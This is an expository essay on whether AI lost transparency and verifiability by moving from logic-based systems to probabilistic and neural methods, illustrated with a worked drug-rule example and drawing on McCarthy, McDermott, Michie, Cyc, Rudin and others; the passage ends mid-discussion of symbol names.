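# Did AI Lose Transparency and Verifiability When It Abandoned Logic?

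## Logic-based AI, its replacement, and what transparency and verifiability mean

In logic-based AI, people write down what a machine needs to know as sentences in a formal language, and a program works out from those sentences what to do. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, proposed this approach in 1958, and similar methods dominated AI research from the 1960s to the 1980s. Researchers turned to probability in the 1990s and to neural networks in the 2010s. Neural networks learn from examples and store the result as large arrays of numbers that nobody wrote and that have no obvious translation into words.

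Some researchers think that with this change AI lost two properties that matter for safety: knowledge that people can inspect, and behaviour that people can prove correct. Others reply that the old systems had these properties only while they were small. The dispute is hard to judge partly because "logic" covered several different things. *Logicist AI* is McCarthy's programme of stating a machine's knowledge in formal logic and having the machine decide by logical inference. *Symbolic AI* is the wider family of methods that work on explicit symbols and rules, whether or not they are based on a formal logic.

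### McCarthy's programme

McCarthy (1963), in *Programs with Common Sense*, sketched a program that draws immediate conclusions from a list of premises. Some conclusions are statements, and others are commands that the program acts on. McCarthy called it the "advice taker" because anyone could improve it just by telling it things, with little knowledge of how it worked inside. McCarthy (1987), in *Mathematical Logic in Artificial Intelligence*, still wanted programs to work this way because whoever supplies a fact need not know how the program will use it, and the same fact can serve many purposes.

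Nilsson (1987), in *Logic and Artificial Intelligence*, called knowledge in this form "declarative", in contrast to procedural knowledge, which exists only in the workings of a program. Nilsson wanted a language at least as expressive as first-order logic. In such a language, one can state that one of two things is true without saying which, that something is false, or that every member of a class has some property.

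A system of this kind has two parts. The *knowledge base* is the stored set of explicit facts and rules, and the *inference engine* is the program that derives conclusions from it. Three rules about an imaginary drug are enough to show both at work:

- Rule 1: an infection with a gram-negative organism (one of two broad classes of bacteria that a laboratory stain tells apart) calls for drug A.
- Rule 2: kidney disease forbids drug A.
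- Rule 3: high creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood, means kidney disease.

In logical notation, with ∀x for "for every patient x" and → for "if … then", they become:

```
Rule 1   ∀x  GramNegative(x)   → CallsFor(x, A)
Rule 2   ∀x  KidneyDisease(x)  → Forbidden(x, A)
Rule 3   ∀x  HighCreatinine(x) → KidneyDisease(x)
```

Suppose the laboratory reports two facts about a patient, Smith. The engine then derives three more:

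```
1   GramNegative(Smith)      laboratory report
2   HighCreatinine(Smith)    laboratory report
3   CallsFor(Smith, A)       from line 1 by Rule 1
4   KidneyDisease(Smith)     from line 2 by Rule 3
5   Forbidden(Smith, A)      from line 4 by Rule 2
```

The notes on the right are the trace, a record of which facts and rules produced each line. A doctor who objects to line 5 can follow it back to Rule 3, decide that the rule is too crude, and change only that rule.

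Lines 3 and 5 are consistent, but they do not settle what to do. Suppose the program recommends a drug whenever some line calls for it and the engine finds no line that forbids it. The program will recommend drug A for Smith, then withdraw the recommendation when the creatinine result arrives. Ordinary logic cannot do this, because adding premises never removes a conclusion (a property called monotonicity). From the late 1970s, McCarthy and others therefore worked on *non-monotonic* logics, in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion.

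Lines 3 to 5 all follow by modus ponens, the rule of inference that derives q from "if p then q" and p. Modus ponens is *sound*, meaning that true premises always give a true conclusion. Nilsson defines soundness more exactly. An interpretation says which objects and relations the symbols stand for, and a model of a set of sentences is an interpretation that makes all of them true. A knowledge base Δ entails a sentence φ, written Δ ⊨ φ, if every model of Δ is also a model of φ. If rules of inference can produce φ from Δ, we write Δ ⊢ φ. The rules are sound if Δ ⊨ φ holds whenever Δ ⊢ φ does, and complete if the converse holds. With sound rules, a computer that only rearranges strings of symbols is guaranteed to derive only true conclusions from true premises.

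But this guarantee holds only if the premises are true. A heavily muscled patient can have high creatinine and healthy kidneys. Rule 3 is false of that patient, so the engine will withhold a drug the patient needs, even though every step of its reasoning is valid. Nilsson acknowledged that the designer never knows what objects and relations the world really contains and has to guess, possibly wrongly. Contradictory premises are worse, because in classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction. If someone had written Rule 2 as "kidney disease means that drug A is not called for", Smith's two laboratory results would have produced a contradiction. In *Rigor mortis*, a reply to Nilsson, Birnbaum (1991) argued that one such contradiction leaves a whole knowledge base without a model, and therefore meaningless on the logicists' own theory of meaning.

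How much of AI ever worked this way? McCarthy's 1987 article graded programs by how far they used logic:

1. Programs with no logical sentences at all. A thermostat is the simplest case. People may find it handy to describe such a machine as having beliefs and goals, but it stores no sentences.
2. Programs that store sentences but reach conclusions by special-purpose procedures instead of general logical inference.
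3. Programs that use first-order logic and real deduction, on premises that hold only inside one narrow domain, so that other programs usually cannot reuse them.
4. Programs that hold general facts about the world in a form any program could use. McCarthy described this level as "still a goal".

*Expert systems*, which were loosely related to logic-based AI, are programs that give advice in a narrow field using rules obtained from human specialists. The famous example is MYCIN, which dealt with infections. The commercial kits for building expert systems in the 1980s stored facts in logical form, usually only facts about particular objects, and kept the rules separate. Many rule-based programs of the time fit the second level. Their rules ran in only one direction. "Smith's creatinine is not high" follows logically from "Smith has no kidney disease" and Rule 3, but a typical rule-based program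 would never draw that conclusion. Adding a true sentence could even spoil such a program. Builders accepted these limitations to make the program fast and to get only the conclusions they had anticipated.

Much working symbolic AI was therefore not fully logicist, and fully general logicist AI did not exist. Anyone who claims that AI lost transparency or verifiability should be able to say at which of these levels AI had it.

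### How logicists lost faith

The best-known attack on logic-based AI is Drew McDermott's "A Critique of Pure Reason", published in 1987 in the journal *Computational Intelligence* with replies from colleagues. McDermott had been a logicist himself, as Reichgelt (1987) pointed out in a review. Israel (1987), in *On McDermott's First Critique*, compared him to an ex-Communist who outdoes every born conservative, but conceded that McDermott was too reasonable for the comparison to fit.

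McDermott criticized the idea that people can and should write down what a program must know before they write the program. One example was whether a paper clip could serve as a key chain. Answering that takes some geometry, some topology and some knowledge of how wire bends. A logicist hopes to state the facts of each subject separately, in the same language, and let deduction combine them. This works only if thinking is mostly deduction, and McDermott had come to believe that "very few interesting inferences are deductions". For example, someone who sees an empty soda cup and concludes how it got there has not deduced the cause from premises.

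McDermott considered six defences of the programme and rejected them all. Two bear directly on transparency. The first was to add a "metatheory", a further set of sentences about how to use the original set. McDermott answered that the metatheory would have to be so powerful that writing it would just be programming under another name. The second was to appeal to non-monotonic logic, which McDermott answered with a counterexample now known as the Yale shooting problem. Someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at Fred. Under the rules, a living person stays alive and a loaded gun stays loaded unless something happens to change that, and firing a loaded gun at a person kills them. Everyone concludes that Fred dies. But when set to assume as few abnormal events as possible, the non-monotonic logics of the time also allowed an outcome in which the gun inexplicably unloads itself during the wait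 and Fred lives.

Anyone can read those five rules, but specialists who had read them did not foresee what would follow from them in their own formalism. Vladimir Lifschitz soon found axioms that give the right answer, but McCarthy wrote in an earlier draft of *Mathematical Logic in Artificial Intelligence* that it remained to be seen whether a large body of common sense could be put into the new formalism without "other unpleasant surprises".

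The replies accepted much of McDermott's critique. McCarthy's *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986) conceded that the soda cup takes more than deduction, but predicted that anyone who built a rival formalism for common sense would end up reintroducing most of logic. Another note in McCarthy's files, *Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986), proposed asking which inferences a machine could usefully carry out as deductions, rather than which inferences are deductions. Geometry is an example, since people judged triangles by eye long before they had a deductive geometry. Doyle's *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology* (1987) largely accepted the critique, arguing that a reasoner has to choose which of endless possible inferences are worth making, and that this choice depends on preferences as well as beliefs. Doyle wanted to keep only the habit of specifying formally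 what a program should do before building it.

Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, relied on knowledge-guided search to find answers and kept logic as a way for people to see the assumptions and steps behind a result. Hewitt (1986), in *Metacritique of Mcdermott's Critique of Pure Reason*, thought McDermott had been too gentle on logic, since real knowledge contradicts itself. For example, one reasonable theory of a nuclear plant implies that the plant is safe and another implies that it is not. But Hewitt also counted it as a strength of deduction that a machine can check a proof from its text alone. These critics had given up on logic as the mechanism of thought but still saw a use for it as a record that people can read or a proof that a machine can check, and these are the uses that matter for safety.

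### From rules to probabilities, and from probabilities to weights

Money ran out at about the same time. *Between the Booms*, a history column in Communications of the ACM, describes how sales of expert systems slumped and attendance at AI conferences fell from its 1986 peak until about 1999. Companies kept using encoded rules but called them "business logic". The new foundation for research was the *Bayesian network*, which Judea Pearl developed in the 1980s. It is a graph of named variables with probabilities that specify how each depends on others. *Bayesian networks* (Darwiche, 2010) explains that people usually draw an arrow from one variable to another when they think the first directly causes the second, and attach to each variable a table of its probabilities given its causes.

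In the drug example, an arrow would run from KidneyDisease to HighCreatinine. Say that 10 per cent of a hospital's patients have kidney disease, that 90 per cent of those have high creatinine, and that 5 per cent of the others do too. The chance that a patient with high creatinine has kidney disease is then

(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 0.67.

The unqualified "means" in Rule 3 has become a probability of two in three. Rule 1 becomes a table of how often drug A clears each kind of infection, and Rule 2 becomes a table of how often it harms patients with and without kidney disease. Choosing the drug now also requires someone to weigh cure against harm, a judgment the rules had built in. But every variable still has a name, and a doctor can still ask where the 5 per cent came from, whether specialists wrote the numbers or a program estimated them from hospital records.

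Bayesian networks still lost some of logic's expressive power. Russell (2014), in *Unifying Logic and Probability*, noted that a basic Bayesian network has a fixed list of variables and cannot state "for every x". By Russell's count, the rules of chess take about one page in first-order logic and about 100,000 pages in a logic that cannot make such statements. Not all probabilistic work kept meaningful parts, either. Starting in the 1970s, Fred Jelinek's speech recognition group at IBM replaced linguistic rules with estimates of how likely one word is to follow another. The group derived these estimates from large amounts of text, including 100 million words of IBM's own legal documents, and the result contained no grammar that a person could read.

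Neural networks completed that change. The idea is as old as AI, and in 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed how to train networks with several layers, but such networks stayed marginal until the 2010s. A network for the drug decision would take laboratory values as numbers, multiply them by weights, add the results, pass the sums through more layers of the same kind, and produce a score for "give drug A". Training adjusts the weights over thousands of past cases until the scores match what doctors did. If the doctors kept drug A from patients with bad kidneys, the network will probably do so too. However, Rule 2 is not stored in any one place. The weights between the named inputs and output have no names, and an engineer who wants to change the rule has no line to edit. This hardly matters with two yes-or-no inputs, since anyone can try all four combinations,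 but it does matter with thousands of inputs and billions of weights. *Interpretability research* tries to find out, after training, what the internal parts of such a network represent and compute.

### Three senses of transparency, two of verifiability

*Transparency* can mean that a system's parts are readable, its results are traceable, or its behaviour is predictable, and a system can have one of these without the others. Parts are readable when a person can say what each stored item means, as with Rule 2. Lipton (2016) calls this decomposability in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. Results are traceable when a person can follow, afterwards, how the system got from a given input to its output. This is close to what Creel calls "run transparency" in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, which is knowledge of a program as it actually ran on one occasion, including its hardware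 and data. Behaviour is predictable when a person can tell in advance what the system will do. Lipton's nearest term is simulatability, which requires that a person can take in the whole model and work through every calculation in reasonable time.

The three-rule program is transparent in every sense, but a larger one may be transparent in only some. With ten thousand such rules, each rule may still be readable and the trace of a given result may still be only five lines long, but nobody can foresee which rules will combine for the next patient. Lipton concluded that an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Researchers still work around this problem. For example, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses Lipton's categories and limits the depth of its standard decision trees to keep them simulatable.

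*Verifiability* is how far people can prove that a system, or something it produces, meets a *formal specification*, a mathematically precise statement of what the system must or must not do. A specification for the drug program might require that it never recommend drug A to a patient with high creatinine. A proof about the reasoner covers every patient. The program infers kidney disease from high creatinine by Rule 3, infers a prohibition from kidney disease by Rule 2, and recommends nothing that it finds forbidden. The proof also has to show that the engine always reaches line 5, which soundness alone does not guarantee. If the engine runs out of time before then, it finds no prohibition and recommends the drug.

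The alternative is a proof about the output, which doesn't require examining the reasoner. Each recommendation must come with its own derivation. A *proof checker*, a small program that mechanically checks whether each step follows, then accepts or rejects the derivation. Hewitt's remark about checking proofs from their text applies here, so it makes no difference whether a person, a logic engine or a neural network found the derivation.

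Both kinds of proof leave a *specification gap*, the difference between a system's specification and what people wanted from it in the world. A frail patient with little muscle can have normal creatinine despite failing kidneys. The program can recommend drug A to that patient and meet its specification, yet cause the harm the specification was meant to prevent. Birnbaum doubted for related reasons that proofs about AI programs would be of much interest.

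### Where the positions part

People disagree about whether readers of a symbolic system could see meaning in the rules themselves or supplied it from the English words that programmers had chosen as symbols. In 1976 McDermott proposed testing this by renaming the symbols and looking again. People also disagree about whether any hand-built knowledge base like Cyc, a project to write down common sense that has run since the 1980s, could have become capable enough for its transparency to be worth having. Whether the users and maintainers of expert systems managed to understand and correct them, and whether anyone proved much about them, are questions of fact.

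People who want AI to regain transparency and verifiability disagree about where to put the logic. *Neurosymbolic AI* combines neural networks with explicit symbolic reasoning, and its value for safety depends on whether the symbolic part stays readable and still controls the system when a network supplies its inputs. Proof-based safety allows the network to remain opaque but requires proofs about what it produces, so it depends on whether people can write specifications for what they care about. Both approaches would matter less if interpretability research alone could make trained networks understandable enough, but people also disagree about how close it is to doing that.

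## The case that AI lost something it had

People who think AI lost something start from how a logic-based system holds its knowledge. The drug program is enough to set out their argument:

1. People can examine the axioms one at a time. A kidney specialist who has never written a program can dispute Rule 3, that high creatinine means kidney disease.
2. Every conclusion carries its derivation, like the five-line trace for Smith.
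3. A false conclusion leads back to a false premise. Because the rules of inference are sound, if Smith's kidneys are healthy, at least one fact or rule in that trace must be false, and someone can repair it there.
4. The symbols have a precise semantics. The program therefore definitely meets a formal specification or definitely does not, and people can try to prove that it does.
5. Learned weights offer none of this. An engineer can print every weight in a network, and every multiplication behind one answer, without finding a premise to dispute.

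The guarantee about false premises applies only to what the program derives. When the program recommends drug A to the frail patient with normal creatinine and failing kidneys, every premise it used may be true. The error comes from a missing rule, which doesn't appear in the trace. Still, a doctor who reads the trace can see that the program checked only creatinine, which is more than the doctor could learn from a list of weights.

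### Early safety arguments for logic

Some people argued for explicit programs on safety grounds decades before neural networks succeeded. In 2013, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, collected several of their statements in *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*. One is from Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science, who wrote in 1977 that AI researchers resembled the Sorcerer's Apprentice, who learned enough magic to set the brooms and buckets to work but not enough to stop them. Boden wanted programs written in ways that would keep people in control, and one of her suggestions was that they should be "intelligible and explicit", with nothing important buried in the code.

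Galliers, who described interacting agents in logic, gave more specific reasons in 1988. If a theory of the agents is written as axioms, a reader can check whether the axioms contradict one another and whether they imply something that nobody expected from the English version. In ordinary code, Galliers argued, the agents' properties are implicit in the whole system, and nobody can isolate the effect of one part. Boden and Galliers were both criticizing opaque programs of their own time, when most AI was symbolic. AI could lose these advantages only in programs that had them, and many working programs fell short of real deduction by McCarthy's grading.

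In a passage of *Reflections on Artificial Intelligence* that MIRI quotes, Whitby (1996) called the safety problems of search programs and knowledge-based systems "as nothing" beside those of newer methods, namely neural networks and genetic algorithms. Genetic algorithms improve candidate programs by random variation and selection. People can test such software on many cases and know that it works, but they will typically never know exactly how it works.

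John Fox and Subrata Das built software for treating patients at a cancer research institute, and in 2000 they published *Safe and Sound*, a book about using AI where small faults can kill. In the preface, they asked whether systems "work for good reasons" as well as whether they work. Fox (2001), in *Safety in AI decision making and planning systems*, explained that they chose logic programming because they wanted design tools with a formal foundation strong enough to give some guarantees of quality. The result was PROforma, a logic-based language for specifying agents that help with medical decisions and care plans. Fox presented logic as a reasonable bet, not as something they had already shown to be safer, and he had warned in 1993 that formal guarantees cover only what designers foresee.

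MIRI summarized this as a "common view" that testing a system from outside gives some confidence in it, and inspecting its workings allows further checks. In this view, logic-based systems are typically easier to inspect than statistical ones, but many of the most useful methods are among the least transparent. A commenter on a forum post about the article, also titled *Transparency in safety-critical systems*, gave a good example of a further check. Quicksort, a standard sorting program, usually takes time proportional to n log n for a list of n items, and testing it on a thousand large random lists will probably confirm this. But someone who studies the code can construct a list that takes time proportional to n². For a million items, that is about 50,000 times as many steps, enough for an attacker to bring a system down.

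MIRI had doubts about the common view. A logical system with 200 rules might be more transparent than a Bayesian network with 200 variables, but the same might not hold for 100,000 rules and 100,000 variables. People can at least query the network for the probability of X, while a logical system may not be able to provide one. One commenter objected that this assumes the network has a variable that means exactly X and that people know which one it is. MIRI also questioned whether "logic-based" and "Bayesian" are the right categories, since either kind of system can express a probabilistic model of the world. It also asked how much apparent transparency comes from a good user interface. These caveats are serious, and the one about size means that logic might have lost its advantage at the sizes that matter even if AI had never abandoned it.

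### Michie's two axes

None of these writers measured transparency. Donald Michie, a founder of AI research in Britain, wanted to judge machine learning separately on how accurately it predicts and how well people can understand what it has learned. In a 1984 talk, published as *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* (Michie, 1985), he made explanation part of the definition of an expert system. He thought software that decides well but cannot explain itself to an expert might be very valuable, but he put it in another category. The expert had to understand the rules and be able to check them mentally, and could edit any that failed.

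Michie did not think people had to write the rules themselves. A good example in his talk is a project on soybean diseases at the University of Illinois in the 1970s. Researchers interviewed Barry Jacobsen, a plant pathologist, and turned his answers into rules that correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of 376 new cases. They also had a program derive rules from 307 diagnosed plants, each described by 35 properties. Those rules got only one of the 376 wrong. Jacobsen worked hard on the handmade rules and raised their accuracy to 93 per cent, then gave up and adopted the machine's rules as reference material. In this case, the learned rules were more accurate than the expert's own and he could still read them, so the argument that AI lost something need not be an argument against machine learning.

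Michie turned the two axes into three criteria in 1988. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, describe them as follows:

- *Weak*: the system predicts better as it gets more data.
- *Strong*: it also states what it has learned in symbolic form.
- *Ultra-strong*: it also teaches what it has learned to people, who then do better than people who studied only the training data.

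A neural network can meet the weak criterion. A list of rules meets the strong one even if nobody can follow it, so only the ultra-strong criterion tests whether people understand. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, express that test as a difference between two groups:

E = τ_ex − τ_h

Here τ_h is the average score on new problems for people who studied only examples, and τ_ex is the average for people who studied the machine's explanation. A system can pass only if E is positive and the difference is statistically significant.

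Ai and colleagues also showed that a system can easily meet the strong criterion and fail the ultra-strong one. A program learned logical rules for finding a faulty part in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible, and language models turned the rules into English. Three language models, two of which had also written explanations, rated explanations made this way above the handmade ones from earlier studies. But people who read the circuit explanations did no better than people who had taught themselves from examples. Short explanations by experts helped, but only for learners who were already doing fairly well.

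Muggleton and colleagues suggest that comprehensibility dropped out of machine learning because accuracy was easy to measure and comprehensibility was not. As a result, definitions from the 1990s, such as Tom Mitchell's, counted only accuracy. In their view, this ultimately favoured statistical methods over symbolic ones.

This is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes how biologists changed methods in the same decade because genome sequencing gave them large amounts of noisy data. Explicit logical rules handled such data badly, while probabilistic models were good at finding genes and classifying proteins. A definition that rewarded comprehensibility might have kept more researchers working on readable methods, but those methods would still have had to deal with noisy data.

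Muggleton and colleagues also report that, before their own experiments with human readers, they knew of no documented attempt to apply Michie's ultra-strong criterion for comprehensibility to any system. This is awkward for anyone who says that AI used to be comprehensible in that strict sense, because people largely assumed that symbolic AI was comprehensible during the years when it dominated.

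### Reasoning that people can audit

Doug Lenat, who led the Cyc project, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of purely neural AI, made the case again after ChatGPT appeared. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, want an AI to answer "why?" again and again until it reaches basic facts, and to give the source of each piece of knowledge on the way. Their example is a person who sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? Cyc's method is to assume that the person is not smiling and derive a contradiction, but the reasoning is easier to follow forwards:

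```
1   She is the person's child            daughters are children
2   The person loves her                 from 1; people love their children
3   The person knows she has walked      people who see an event know who did what
4   She has achieved something           a first step is a significant achievement
5   The person is happy                  from 2, 3, 4; a loved one's achievement

makes people happy
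6   The person is smiling                from 5; happy people smile
```

A reader can dispute each line. Some parents don't love their children, and some happy people don't smile. Lenat and Marcus accept this, and because nearly all of Cyc's rules are true only by default, they call the result a strong argument rather than a proof. Cyc often produces arguments of a hundred steps. If each step held 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all hundred would hold together only 37 per cent of the time. The trace helps an auditor locate a mistake, but the auditor still has to check the steps.

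When arguments conflict, Cyc usually follows the more specific one. Lenat and Marcus imagine Fred, a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria. Most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, but most residents of Vitoria, they suppose, speak Basque, so Cyc should conclude that Fred speaks Basque. In reality, most people in Vitoria speak Spanish at home. This mistake unintentionally shows the value of auditable reasoning, because anyone who knows the city can spot the false premise and correct it.

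Explicit steps can also be useful when nobody yet knows whether the conclusion is true. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, Cyc looked for chains of causes that could explain the many correlations researchers had found between patients' mutations and their diseases. Most of these correlations were probably noise. One chain ran from a mutation through a gene, a protein and several reactions to early osteoporosis. It also implied that the patient should have slightly raised vitamin D, so researchers had something further to check in the patient database, which the correlation alone would not have given them.

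Lenat and Marcus (2023) tell of a doctor who asked ChatGPT for the source of a surprising answer and got a convincing reference to an article that did not exist. *LLMs as Knowledge Workers* (Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues, 2026) argues that a language model's explanations are rationalizations after the fact, and that when it invents something, "there is no knowledge base or reasoning trace to inspect and correct". Models have improved a great deal since 2023, but this objection does not depend on how often they make things up. Many current models do write out their reasoning before they answer, so part of the objection now depends on whether that text records what actually produced the answer.

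OntoAgent, a system that Nirenburg and colleagues built, has an entry for "bake" in which a human prepares food, the food is a baked good, and the instrument is an oven. If the system misinterprets a sentence about baking potatoes in a campfire, someone can find the line about ovens and correct it.

Kalmykov and Kalmykov (2024), in *Towards eXplicitly eXplainable Artificial Intelligence*, go much further and call symbolic AI "a completely transparent white box". They also list four barriers that have kept it out of wide use. One is that ordinary words are vague and ambiguous, which leads to errors in automatic inference. This is hard to reconcile with complete transparency, because if "kidney disease" can mean several things, a doctor can read Rule 2 and still not know which patients it covers.

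### Was opacity the price of accuracy?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, thinks that opaque systems often don't work better than simple ones, though better performance is the usual explanation for why people accepted them. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) concentrates on structured data, which fits in a table with meaningful columns, such as age or number of arrests. On such data, Rudin says, simple models often predict about as well as deep networks.

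The best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial product that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 factors. Using data from Broward County, Florida, a program called CORELS produced a model that fits in four lines:

```
IF       age 18–20 and male                    predict arrest within 2 years
ELSE IF  age 21–23 and 2–3 prior offences      predict arrest
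ELSE IF  more than 3 prior offences            predict arrest
ELSE                                           predict no arrest
```

Rudin reports that it is about as accurate as COMPAS. CORELS searches for the list of rules f that minimizes

(share of training cases that f gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules in f).

With λ = 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it removes errors on at least one per cent of the training cases. The short list also gives clerks fewer factors to mistype. If they mistype one factor in a hundred, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 factors will contain at least one error. A judge can also see that the four-line list leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. COMPAS leaves it out too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

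However, COMPAS is a poor stand-in for a neural network. Experts designed it, and Rudin thinks people could interpret it if the company published it. The comparison shows the harm done by secrecy and needless complexity, but it offers little evidence about learned weights. Rudin's work on New York's electricity grid is better evidence. The team compared algorithms for predicting failures and found they differed by at most one per cent on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results helped much more, because it exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. After several rounds of corrections, the most accurate models were simple ones with meaningful variables.

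Rudin also rejects the compromise of keeping the opaque model and adding a second model to explain it. If the second model's output matches the first's 90 per cent of the time, it misrepresents the first model in the other 10 per cent of cases. Even when the outputs match, the two models may be using different information.

But Rudin's argument about accuracy depends on someone having found meaningful columns of data. The soybean program needed them too, and Michie knew of no source for them except a specialist in the field. A photograph comes as pixels, and nobody can tell from one dark pixel whether it shows a dog. Similarly, a rule about a single word rarely settles what a sentence means. Nobody managed to list properties that would let short rules recognize objects or hold a conversation, and neural networks succeeded largely because they learn such properties themselves. Rudin grants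 that deep learning brought "major performance gains" in computer vision, but hopes researchers can build some kinds of interpretability into such networks without making them less accurate. So the case against a trade-off is strong for bail decisions and many medical risk scores, but it does not extend to the language models that now worry people most.

Rudin proposed that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model if an interpretable one performs equally well. A regulator could adopt this rule without deciding whether symbolic AI could have produced a chatbot.

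### Having the properties and keeping them

The statement that AI lost transparency and verifiability combines two claims. The first is that symbolic systems had these properties. The second is that AI could have kept them and still become as capable as it is now. Someone who accepts the first claim but rejects the second would conclude that AI lost these properties but that giving them up was not a mistake.

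There is good evidence for a modest version of the first claim. Jacobsen could read the soybean rules, and Cyc's users can trace an answer to its sources. King describes Adam, a robot that represented competing hypotheses about yeast genes in logic, chose and ran experiments to decide between them, and discovered things no one had known. These systems had readable parts or traceable results, but that does not mean anyone could predict what a large one would do or had proved much about it.

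The second claim is much weaker, and some of the best evidence against it comes from people who regret the loss. In 1984, nearly ten years after the first demonstrations, Michie thought that no more than ten expert systems were making money. Tests in his laboratory had shown that the more complex a skill is, the less of it experts can put into words. Learning rules from examples avoided this problem for soybeans, where someone could list 35 relevant properties. Lenat and Marcus concede that Cyc often knows too little and reasons too slowly, and that chatbots are much better at conversation. They now want to combine Cyc with chatbots.

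Nirenburg and colleagues likewise say that AI turned to learning from data after repeated attempts to cut the cost of building knowledge bases had only moderate success. Their own knowledge base took three decades to build and has about 9,000 concepts. They hope that language models can now do this work, which would let AI recover what it gave up because of the cost. When OntoAgent encounters an unfamiliar word, a language model proposes an entry and the system checks it against its existing knowledge. For example, it can infer from "He baked a strudel for dessert" that a strudel is a baked good. A person reviews entries that contradict existing knowledge, and the rest are added automatically. But a false entry may not contradict anything. If the model classified strudel as a kind of bread, the entry might well pass. Someone would still have to read the entries to catch such mistakes, and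 knowledge bases were expensive because they took so much of people's time.

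## The case that the transparency lay only in the names

A kidney specialist can dispute Rule 3 because it contains the words "high creatinine" and "kidney disease". The inference engine only checks whether one string of characters matches another, so it would work the same way if each term were replaced throughout by a different string. Some critics conclude that symbolic systems look readable because programmers used English names for their own benefit, and that readers mistake their own knowledge for knowledge in the program.

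### McDermott's renaming test

Drew McDermott made this criticism in 1976, eleven years before his attack on logicism, in the article "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity". *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes one of its examples. A programmer who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what the program was supposed to show, and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". McDermott called such names wishful mnemonics. He advised the programmer to call the loop G0034 instead and see whether anyone believes that G0034 carries out some part of understanding.

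McDermott applied the same test to stored knowledge. A program might contain IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND). Replacing STATE-OF-MIND with a meaningless token gives IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), which McDermott thought "looks much more dubious". In *Truly Part of You*, Yudkowsky replaces all three names and gets G1071(G1072, G1073), which might be about happiness, apples or hamburgers. He points out that the program can't restore the English names once someone deletes them.

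### The drug rules without their names

With a random token for each name, the three drug rules become:

```
Rule 1   ∀x  G0412(x) → G0977(x, G0138)
Rule 2   ∀x  G0653(x) → G0291(x, G0138)
Rule 3   ∀x  G0820(x) → G0653(x)
```

The two laboratory reports about Smith, who is now G0505, lead to the same derivation as before:

```
1   G0412(G0505)            given
2   G0820(G0505)            given
3   G0977(G0505, G0138)     from line 1 by Rule 1
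4   G0653(G0505)            from line 2 by Rule 3
5   G0291(G0505, G0138)     from line 4 by Rule 2
```

The program recommends G0138 when it finds a line with G0977 and no line with G0291, so it still withholds the drug from Smith. A reader can tell that line 5 depends on line 2 and that line 3 does not. But the reader cannot tell from the program that the rules are about medicine. They could equally be rules about old houses, under which damp walls call for a certain paint, a preservation order forbids it, and every house built before 1700 has a preservation order. In Nilsson's terms, the hospital and the houses can both be models of the same sentences.

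In *Are Names Meaningful?*, De Rooij, Beek and colleagues (2016) give a similar example from the Semantic Web, a large body of facts published online in a logical format. In one version, item1024 is a tent and a shop sells it. A scrambled version changes item1024 to jufn1024 and Tent to Ufou. They treat the two versions as having the same formal meaning, and remark that the readable one could even mislead people, since item1024 might really be a dinosaur crossing a shallow lake.

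They also tested, on 544,504 real datasets, whether an item's name helps to predict which classes its publisher put it in or which properties the publisher recorded for it. In datasets with at least a few hundred statements, it usually did. In many of the larger ones, names alone could predict more than half of this information. But the method only groups names that begin with the same characters, so moving every letter one place along the alphabet, which turns "item" into "jufn", would give the same result. The result is good evidence that publishers name things systematically, but not that a reader can rely on the word "tent" to mean a tent.

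### Can the rules bring the names back?

Logicists had a possible answer in Pat Hayes's 1978 proposal to write down in logic everything that ordinary people know about the physical world. Davis (1998) explains in *The Naive Physics Perplex* that Hayes wanted many facts for each concept, because a sparse set would not "pin down exactly enough the meanings of the tokens".

Readers can sometimes recover missing names from structure, as in arithmetic. Suppose someone prints the addition table for 0 to 9 but replaces the numbers 0 to 18 with random tokens. A reader who suspects that the table shows addition can work out which number each token stands for. One token leaves the others unchanged when added to them, so it is zero. Of the rest, only one is never the sum of two non-zero numbers, so it is one. Adding one to itself gives two, and so on up to eighteen. But a reader could not recover the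 names from a program that stored only Plus-Of(Seven, Six) = Thirteen, which is one of Yudkowsky's examples.

The drug program has three rules for five relations, which is far too few to determine what the relations mean. Even a dense set of rules fixes only how the symbols relate to each other, not what they stand for. The addition table, for example, is the same whether the numbers count sheep or pills.

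Few people tried what Hayes proposed. Davis found it hard to think of more than a dozen researchers who had done this kind of work, even on a generous reading. Those who tried found that English words did not settle what the symbols should mean. Hayes told Davis that he had once spent two hours arguing about whether a wall picture is "in" the room. Someone who later read In(Picture, Room) would not know that its meaning had been debated.

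Copeland (1997), in *CYC*, found a related problem in Cyc, a much larger system. Suppose the formal version of "the substance gold is valuable" is "every member of the set of gold things is valuable." The English sentence implies that a buckle that isn't gold would have been valuable if it had been. The formal version doesn't imply this, because the buckle is not in the set. A reader who sees the name "gold" will probably expect the English meaning.

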